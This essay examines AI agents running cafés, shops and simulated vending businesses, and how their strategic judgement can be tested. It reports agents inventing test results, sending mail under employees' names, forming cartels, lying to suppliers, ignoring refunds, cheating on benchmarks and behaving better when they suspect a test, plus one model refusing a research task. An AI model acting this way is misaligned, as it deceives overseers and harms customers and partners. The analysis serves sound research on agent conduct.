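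Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the bill for Mona's tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, matches or exceeds the takings. If nine customers spend $8 each, the café takes $72, or $9 an hour over an eight-hour day, which wouldn't pay one Swedish barista, let alone the rent. Its early sales, spread over three or four weeks, came to between $200 and $270 a day. The cause of the fall is less clear than the results, but some of it would have happened anyway as the novelty wore off.

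### HurumoAI and invented progress

The agents at the start-up HurumoAI remembered things that had never happened, the reverse of Mona's forgetting. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 and gave nearly all the jobs, including chief executive, to AI agents. He described the experience in the Wired article *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025) and in his podcast *Shell Game*.

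The agent that served as head of technology once phoned Ratliff to report that user testing had finished and that the product's mobile performance had improved by 40%. There had been no user testing, and there was no product. The software then added a summary of the call to the agent's memory document, as it did with everything the agent said or did. The next time the agent checked on the project, it found the invented tests recorded as fact.

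Invented facts accumulate in an agent's memory if nobody removes them. If each week's notes have a 5% chance of containing one, the chance that the memory has none after half a year is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. A larger context window would have prevented some of Mona's forgetting, but it would only have kept HurumoAI's invented facts in memory for longer. The remedy is the same as for Vendo, the agent that recorded items as bought when they weren't. A test should count as done only when the testing software itself reports a result.

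Claudius had the same weakness in the first phase of Project Vend. For a day it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, in which it was told that somebody had altered it as an April Fool's joke. The invented explanation happened to help, because Claudius stopped claiming to be human after "remembering" it.

HurumoAI's agents also had trouble starting and stopping work. They mostly did nothing until a message or a calendar entry prompted them. When Ratliff joked that their talk of weekend hikes sounded like a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the credit that paid for them. He and a student helping him then limited the number of turns each agent could take in a meeting. After about three months the company had a working prototype, a program that wastes time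 on the internet for the user and sends a summary. The agents could produce software when a person kept them on task, but Ratliff was doing much of a chief executive's work.

### Who stepped in, and on what

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that its businesses have no human "decision-makers", though they employ people for physical work. The AI agents make most daily choices about stock and prices, but people stopped or corrected decisions in all four businesses.

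| Business | Work left to people | What people stopped or corrected | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Restocking, deliveries, confirming purchases | Onion contract, an unlawful wage offer, a false chief executive | Every purchase, with no count of the rest |
| Andon Market | Opening up, shelving, guarding against theft | Breaches of labour law | "Several times" on labour law |
| Andon Café | Making coffee, identity checks | Emails in employees' names, eggs in the oven | Whenever an identity check was unavoidable |
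| HurumoAI | Prompting the agents, help with software | Endless chat, false progress reports | Routinely |

The office shop had the tightest control because Claudius could not pay for anything itself and had to go to a person before every purchase. Office employees also corrected it in conversation. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague then pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse the appointment.

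Luna and Mona could spend money without asking, so people usually found out afterwards. In Stockholm, an Andon Labs employee based nearby dealt with the till and technical problems but rarely came in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). People also had to handle tasks that required Sweden's BankID, such as business registration and tax. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona wrote to the authorities about an alcohol licence under the names of Andon Labs employees. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon sent another message in a different colleague's name. Removing its ability to send mail as someone else would have prevented this.

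Outsiders also corrected some mistakes. Mona applied to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had drawn without ever seeing the street, and the police sent it back for revision. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects to experiments that create work like this for people who never agreed to take part. His objection is fair, and the work would grow quickly if thousands of agents sent in applications of that quality.

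People stepped in mostly to deal with legal matters, identity checks and plainly absurd plans, and they seem to have let bad business decisions stand. The café went without fresh food from the summer until at least November, although the baristas could see customers leaving. An ordinary owner would have ordered some, but Andon Labs presumably wanted to find out what Mona would do.

Andon Labs chose the street for Luna's store, signed the lease, guaranteed the wages and stepped in on labour law. Luna therefore overstated its own responsibility when it wrote in a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*, that if the store failed, "it's my failure", and not that of engineers working behind the scenes. A useful record would list each intervention with its date, its subject and what the agent would otherwise have done. An owner could then see how often an agent needed help, and whether it needed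 only a signature or had to be rescued from a serious problem. California has long required similar reporting from companies testing self-driving cars, which must disclose how often a human driver takes over.

### No human-run twin

To know how much of a loss is due to the AI, one would have to compare two results for the same shop:

effect of the AI = profit with the AI in charge − profit with a person in charge

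Andon Labs has observed how its gift shop performs under an AI manager, but not how it would perform under a human one. There is no comparison shop with a human manager and the same rent, budget and telephone checkout. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months. Lukas Petersson has said that humans could hardly do much better with Anthropic's vending machine, but this is an opinion, and nobody has measured how well they would do.

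Without a human-run comparison, the results could make the AI look better or worse than it is. Some people visit only because an AI is in charge, and newspapers on several continents have given both businesses free publicity. According to Luna's own post, curiosity won't sustain a three-year lease. Staff also quietly correct mistakes, and because their wages are guaranteed, nobody resigns over a missed payday. A human manager, on the other hand, would have put price tags on the goods, could have used BankID, and wouldn't have needed $4,000 of tokens a month, though their salary would probably have been higher than that.

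Nor can one twin settle the matter, because shops differ for reasons unrelated to their managers. Suppose the gap in monthly profit between two similar shops typically varies by $5,000 (one standard deviation) through luck alone, and human managers are really better by $2,500 a month. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference after one month, at the usual 5% standard of significance, the number of pairs would have to be about

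*n* = (2.8 × 5,000 ÷ 2,500)² ≈ 31

At $100,000 per shop, 31 pairs of shops would tie up $6.2 million. Vending machines would be far cheaper. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven machines with total sales of just over $14,000 and more than 500 users. An experimenter could also alternate human and AI managers on the same machine, though each would take over the other's stock and any customers the other had annoyed.

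In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, so that other people can hand a company over to agents. This could produce many more cases of agents running businesses. But owners who volunteer will differ from those who don't, and some will hand over a business because it is already failing. A fair comparison would need owners who agree to have either a person or an agent, chosen at random, take over.

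## Can strategic judgement be learned and tested?

Strategic judgement is hard to learn or test because a firm makes only a few large decisions and finds out late, and imperfectly, how they turned out. An agent that loses money with one shop might do better with the next, as human shopkeepers sometimes do, but only if it can draw correct lessons from the results of its decisions. An owner choosing between an agent and a person also needs results to judge which of them makes better decisions.

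### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had opposite views of experts, tried to work out when experts should be trusted. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure of his judgements, but reports from the training school showed they were almost worthless.

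The two agreed that experience produces skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for certain signs to go with certain outcomes, and people must get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses who care for sick newborns work under both conditions, and some can spot an infection before a blood test does. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise is already reflected in its price. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under conditions that researchers can specify.

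Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A chief executive who doubts a new product and gives it a tiny budget can similarly cause the failure she expected.

At the subscription firm, an agent that answers 50 support requests a day gets over 18,000 cases a year, and usually knows within hours whether the customer is satisfied. An agent that decides which markets to enter might get four cases a year and wait two years for each result. By then, a rival, a recession or the sales team may have affected the result more than the decision did.

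Neither software nor people can learn a pattern that doesn't exist, but software may have an advantage where the signs are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. A formula gives a weak sign the same weight every time, while people judge the same case differently on different days. The formulas were still often wrong, and building them required records of many similar cases.

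### Learning from a handful of cases

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked what organisations do when they have hardly any past cases to learn from. One method is to learn more from each event. The subscription firm has raised its price only once, but it can look at which customers left, what they wrote beforehand and what the sales team had expected. Another is to study events that nearly happened or might have happened, as airlines learn from near-collisions as well as crashes.

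An agent should be good at both studying events closely and imagining how they could have gone differently, since it can read every support ticket and write a hundred alternative histories overnight. But March and colleagues warn that such methods don't guarantee valid knowledge, and a hundred analyses of one price rise still rest on a single event. They also point out that an organisation needs its members to agree on an interpretation of events as well as to get it right, and that one aim can interfere with the other. An agent with a single memory file reaches agreement very easily, because once it records that customers left because of the price, every later session starts from that belief.

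### Nearly 200 years of decisions

Suppose an owner wants to know whether a strategist is any better than a coin. To keep the sum simple, every decision turns out either right or wrong, each is independent of the others, and guessing would be right half the time. If the strategist is really right with probability *q*, the number of decisions needed is about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*q* − 0.5)]²

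The 1.96 corresponds to at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that a guesser's record differs from chance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% probability of recognising real skill.

| Strategist is right | Decisions needed | Years at four large decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | about 780 | 195 |
| 60% | about 194 | 48 |
| 70% | about 47 | 12 |
| 80% | about 20 | 5 |

An owner could therefore detect a brilliant strategist within a few years, but would never detect one who is only slightly good. Comparing an agent with a human manager is harder, because the owner doesn't know either one's true success rate. If one is right 55% of the time and the other 50%, the owner would need a record of about 1,560 decisions from each to tell them apart.

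If 100 people made 20 decisions over five years by pure guessing, about six of them would be right at least 14 times. Kahneman and Klein suspect that many leaders praised in business books for their gut feeling were mainly lucky. Some AI agents with good records will also have been mainly lucky, particularly if a vendor runs a hundred and advertises the best six.

Counting right and wrong decisions ignores how much each one gains or loses. A strategist who is wrong four times out of five can still make a fortune if the fifth decision earns far more than the other four lose. Measuring profit would account for this, but luck is harder to rule out when most of the profit comes from a few very large wins.

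### Getting more cases, and what can go wrong

One agent can run many businesses at once, which no human chief executive can. If copies of an agent run 200 small firms and each makes four large decisions a year, the owner has 800 decisions after one year. Unfortunately, they aren't independent. A recession hits all 200 firms, and the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two firms' results is *ρ*, then *k* firms provide only as much information as

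*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, the 200 firms count as about 18. Even a million firms would count as fewer than 20. At four rounds of decisions a year, and if each round brings fresh luck, the test would take almost 11 years instead of one.

The owner can remove much of this problem by assigning a random half of the firms to the agent and the rest to people or a fixed rule. A recession then hurts both halves, and the difference between them is still some evidence about the managers. The result may hold only for the conditions of the trial. For example, an agent that does well in a boom may do badly in a slump. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* makes this point about randomised trials in management generally. Competition between the firms also spoils the comparison, since one manager's gain can be another's loss.

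Simulators let an agent practise thousands of decisions in an afternoon, but repetition can't correct a wrong model of the customers. Suppose the subscription firm's simulator is set to a monthly cancellation rate of 3.2% at $22, when the true rate is 5%. In the simulator, the higher price brings in $687,500 over the life of the subscriptions, against $667,000 at the old price, so the agent learns to raise the price. In the real market, the higher price brings in $440,000. More practice would only reinforce the mistake. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) suggests building "market engines" in which models could practise, as robots practise in simulated physics before they handle real objects. But engineers know how objects fall much better than anyone knows how customers will react to a product they have never seen.

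An early indicator, such as cancellations in the first month, gives results sooner but measures success less accurately. Suppose it agrees with the final outcome 80% of the time, whoever made the decision. A strategist who is right 55% of the time will then appear right only 53% of the time (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2), and the owner needs about 2,180 decisions instead of 780 to distinguish this from chance. With many firms, this may be worthwhile, because a year's worth of less accurate results now can be more useful than accurate ones in five years.

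An agent may also behave differently once its position depends on the indicator. If it has to keep first-month cancellations low, it can hide the cancel button or give unhappy customers a free month. It may do this without intending to cheat, because any change that improves the number looks like a success. Early results are also easier to notice than later ones. The Stockholm café's agent could see the unsold pastries but not the customers who left hungry.

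Early results are better used to test forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the simulated software company, it forecast the company's cash for four future dates. An owner who asks for such forecasts before every large decision can check several results from each decision. Because the forecasts overlap, four from one decision provide less evidence than four separate decisions would. They would still show fairly soon if an agent is always too hopeful, but not if it had overlooked a better option.

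### AI and people in the same simulation

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), by researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school and their colleagues, describes a game in which 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, beat the best human players on most measures. But the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the top students, because GPT-4o coped badly with shocks such as the fall in demand during the pandemic.

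*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used Back Bay Battery, a standard business school exercise. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology brings in the rest. Around the fourth year, the established battery faces cheap foreign competition, while the new one needs several years of steady investment before demand takes off. Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, and the player is fired if their forecasts are too far off or they lose money three years in a row.

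The study tested 34 models and compared the main ones with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Since the models might have read about the exercise, Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products. Of six models they checked, four could explain how to win when given the real name, but none could when given the invented one. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery.

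OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 also beat the students' average. The more advanced models that followed, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They tended to earn good profits from the old battery and neglect the new one. In one run, GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology because of long lead times. Removing the risk of dismissal didn't change the pattern. Telling the models to focus on the new technology helped GPT-5 slightly, but it made o3-mini spend so much that it was dismissed early.

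These results show that a model can get better at science questions and worse at a strategy exercise. But part of the decline comes from how the exercise was scored. Nobody told the models that the new battery's revenue in year eight would count for a third of the score, and an owner who wanted cash over all eight years might have preferred GPT-5. The students had also taken a course on this kind of problem and played at home without supervision. The newest models in the study date from the end of 2025, so it can't show whether later models have the same weakness.

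Dai and colleagues found similar caution when they tested how models divide a budget between divisions. The most common fault, found in 21 of the 65 plans, was being too timid for the company's situation. In one case, a division's market had shrunk by 35%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the company's resources. The models tested were small or old, and the study didn't compare them with humans. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, spent heavily from the start in its simulated company.

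### Picking which ventures will raise money

A simulator's designers know the answers in advance. To test judgement about outcomes that nobody yet knew, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products before they exist. Between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the projects were still raising money, AI models and people predicted which would raise the most. They all worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the sums raised so far.

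Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and the researchers turned its 870 choices into a ranking. They also recruited 346 managers online, who each made about three comparisons. The researchers combined the managers' answers into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without using AI.

| Who predicted | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money in their own top five |
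|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The paper also reports that the best investor ranked roughly 60% of pairs correctly, but 67% fits the correlation better.

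An agent doesn't have to be a very good strategist to match many of the people who now do the work. The weakest investor did about as well as a coin toss, and the managers' overall ranking was not clearly better than chance. In Philip Tetlock's study, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, experienced experts' long-term forecasts of political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

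Gemini clearly ranked the projects better than the managers did, but its lead over the best investor could be chance (*p* = 0.063). The 435 pairs come from only 30 results, so one surprise success changes the answer to 29 pairs at once. Projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926, so an investor mostly needs to find the few big winners, and the managers' combined ranking did that about as well as the good models (last column). Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which is worse than Gemini alone.

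A second sample of 26 projects produced slightly lower correlations for the models, with no human predictions for comparison. In both samples, the outcome was known within weeks and depended on what the public would pay for, not on how well anyone ran the company afterwards. So there is decent evidence that models can rank other people's proposals at least as well as many managers, but much less evidence on whether they can choose a strategy and make it work.

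### Forecasting and learned taste

Forecasting tests cover a much wider range of events. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It grades forecasts by their Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may well have closed.

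Forecasting is easier to learn than strategy because researchers can ask hundreds of questions at once, and each has a date by which the answer will be known. A strategist also has to think of the questions. If nobody asks whether a rival might start giving the product away, excellent forecasts on other questions won't help if that happens. Forecasting scores don't measure how well someone handles this part of Knightian uncertainty.

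Training can also teach a model judgements that people find hard to explain. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked models to sort pitches for management research into four levels of quality. Eleven leading models barely beat chance. Models that the researchers had trained on journals' past decisions about what to publish did better than both the leading models and human experts. A company could try the same with its records of approved and rejected projects. But the trained models learned what journals accept, and a model trained on a board's past decisions would learn the board's preferences and repeat its mistakes.

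*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also measured agreement with people, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the experts' preferred choice 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which one in each pair was better.

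### TasteVal and the advantage of quick results

The similarly named *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does score real outcomes. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing a model's training data. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and reports the results, so programming skill matters little. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total.

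The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt on each as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed

to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence that AI can learn to choose good experiments, a kind of judgement that many people expected to stay human for longer. However, the human standard is the best of about three people on each problem, not the best of 24. Opus 5.5 also refused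 one of the eight problems, which made little difference to its result. Models' final scores, regardless of the chip time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, so efficiency has improved much faster than the quality of the final results.

The models were still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Results vary far more in a business, so an agent with that habit would change its strategy after every good or bad month.

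None of the models' official solutions contained a component that was new to the research literature. Attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly followed an existing recipe, while more efficient ones mostly combined known methods. The experts combined known methods in 72% of their solutions, and none of theirs was wholly new either. So the test shows that an agent can beat good researchers without a special gift for new theories, but it can't show whether people have such a gift.

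TasteVal meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any open-ended work could. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little chance, and the problem doesn't react to the solver as a rival would. A failed experiment uses some chip time, and the next one starts from the same place. This let Jaffe and Sherburn collect more than 900 attempts by AI models. A firm that makes four large decisions a year would need over two centuries to make as many. Researchers also chose the problems in advance, whereas a chief executive has to decide which problem to fund.

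Models sometimes cheat even when they have a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn found that some had broken the rules by training on data meant for checking their progress, although an audit found no such violations in the final solutions of the newest leading models. To see how much the score helps, the researchers hid it on four of the problems and left the models to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the score. But the drop fits the wider gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended work. Without the score, Opus 5.0 usually built a substitute from public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would be, but a firm entering a new market may have no such data.

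## Does an agent told to make a profit stay honest and lawful?

An owner who tells an agent to make a profit usually also expects it to obey the law, tell suppliers the truth and refund customers who paid and got nothing. She seldom writes this down, because most human managers already know it. Economists study this kind of gap between what an owner wants and what an agent does as the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different aims, or knows things the other person can't check. Even an AI agent with no aims of its own may cause trouble by pursuing the stated goal harder than the owner intended.

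In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, the agent is told that only its bank balance after one year will count. That balance leaves out unpaid refunds, promises to suppliers and any fine that would come after the year ends.

### The arithmetic of price-fixing

Suppose two competing shops agree not to undercut each other, which is a crime in the United States under the Sherman Act of 1890. For one of the shops, the agreement brings in $3,000, the fine is $20,000 and the chance of detection is 10%:

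expected gain = $3,000 − 0.10 × $20,000 = $1,000

An agent that counts only money will make the agreement. It would refuse if the chance of detection were above 15%, or the fine above $30,000. The $3,000 comes from customers, but the agent doesn't count their loss. It also doesn't count the risk of prison, which might deter a human manager.

An agent that treats the law as a limit rejects the agreement without calculating whether it would make money. If the chance of detection were 20%, an agent that weighs the risk of a fine against the profit would reject it too, because the expected fine of $4,000 is more than the gain. The two behave differently only when enforcement is weak, so an owner who has only watched her agent under strict supervision can't tell which kind she has.

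### Three agents on one street

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran a contest with hardly any enforcement. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each had a machine on a simulated tourist street. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could report each other to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply and that nobody intervened.

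Sol proposed the first cartel, under which nobody would sell drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). If 90 customers a day split evenly between three machines at $2.15, each machine makes a daily profit of $19.50 (30 × $0.65). A machine that charges $2.14 and wins all 90 makes $57.60 (90 × $0.64). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched Sol's price the next day. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking it.

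According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus then accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it. Opus proposed that each agent sell different products, then turned down another price floor because that might violate the Sherman Act. The Act also forbids competitors to divide up a market, so Opus applied the law rather selectively. Later Opus offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items.

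Opus proposed or joined a cartel in all six games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm, because customers benefit when a cartel member cuts its price. The deceit should worry an owner more, because an agent that deceives a cartel partner might also deceive a lawful business partner. After dropping one agreement with Kimi, Opus said nothing about it for a week.

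Opus also invented cheaper offers from other suppliers to push prices down. Without being asked, it set up a wholesale business and offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, threatening a price war if they refused. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games. In one game it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. Sol paid $655 in refunds, or about $109 a game, and still won. Its final balance was about $7,400, against $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi, so treating customers decently cost it around 1.5% of its balance.

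TechRepublic gives Opus's balance in this contest as $11,182, but that figure is its average over five games in the single-player test, which Andon Labs lists as $11,181.87. Opus had nobody to fix prices with in those games, so cartels can't explain its record. In the contest, where it did have partners, it came second.

### Fable 5's excuses and Opus 4.8's caution

In another Andon Labs simulation, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12 (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But even allowing for that, it wrote about coordinating prices more than twice as often.

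Fable 5 often found an excuse for dishonest or unlawful behaviour. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it would do. Training may also have made fraud easier for the model to recognise as a crime than a friendly email about prices.

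Opus 4.8 behaved better. Andon Labs found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels and raised its main drink prices by about 34% under one of them. When it declined to collude, it seemed to fear a penalty. In one case it wrote that colluding would be "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, but these are the reasons one would expect from an agent that weighs the likely penalty against the profit, and such an agent might decide to collude once it learned that nobody was enforcing the rules.

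Opus 4.8 also earned less, mostly for reasons unrelated to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine nearly empty. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, though perhaps partly because Opus 4.7 sometimes deceived suppliers.

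### Whether misconduct pays

Results from later models show more clearly how conduct relates to profit. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard, its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the results already described. Every agent started with $500.

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
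| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels, lied to suppliers, ignored refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and broke it, paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Never colluded, quoted real prices |

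Astra, the agent that earned most, was also honest. Its model fees are $810 a year, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, but it is still about $380 ahead of Sol after fees. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 refused to join any cartel and finished ahead of Fable 5, which had started all of them.

None of this shows that an agent can be honest without losing profit, because Astra may simply be a better trader. A single lie can save money. In one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents a can. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, so a lapse of memory doesn't explain the false price.

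Measuring how much profit an agent loses by being honest would require running the same model with and without a rule against false claims. Comparing successive versions of a model doesn't measure this. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times, and it earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 when playing alone. Its refusals can't have caused that drop, because when playing alone it had nobody to collude with.

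### Agents that know it is a test

One objection is that the agents knew they were in a simulation, so they may have acted differently than they would in a real business. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Inc. Russia reports that the researchers accept that the models knew, and regard the contest as a set of observations rather than a firm ranking of which models are trustworthy.

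Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. This matters because an agent in a real shop could mistake a real customer for a simulated one. Suppose a customer asks for a $5 refund, and the agent counts the harm of refusing as $20 if the customer is real and zero if the customer is simulated. It will refuse whenever it thinks the chance that the customer is real is below 25%. A model that did much of its training in simulated businesses could easily put the chance that low for a real customer.

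Misconduct also happens in the real world. Mona, the café agent, wrote to officials under employees' names. Nobody has reported a cartel among the real shops, but their agents weren't competing with other agents nearby.

An agent can also look better than it is because it knows it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. Later models seem to have gone further. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI's models may be moving in the same direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and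 Sol* (thezvi), a newsletter's review of the models' safety report, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse for its conduct, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested. These results could both be explained if a model's conduct depends on what it thinks the test is for. It might play to win when it is scored in dollars, but behave well when it thinks its behaviour is being tested. If so, an owner can learn little from either result about how an agent would act when it believes the money is real and nobody is watching.

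Suspecting a test can also make an agent worse at business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, says that Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper on the vending simulation, including how it models demand. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It was partly right, since the designers had built in dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. But it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

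### Anthropic's low deception rate for Opus 5

Opus 5 did much better in Anthropic's own tests. According to TechFeed, the company reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. Its overall score for misaligned behaviour, 2.3, was also better than those of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Andon Labs, by contrast, found no deception in Opus 4.8 and plenty in Opus 5.

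The two companies measured different things. Anthropic used standard audit environments, while the Arena combines a profit target, competitors and weak supervision for a simulated year. Suppose 2% of the scenarios in an audit involve bargaining for profit, and a model lies in half of those and in no others. Its overall deception rate is 1%, but it will lie half the time for an owner who uses it to bargain for profit.

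Longer runs also give a model more chances to lie. A year in the vending simulation takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a lie, the chance of getting through 3,000 messages without one would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The two results can therefore both be right, though the Arena is closer to the job of running a business.

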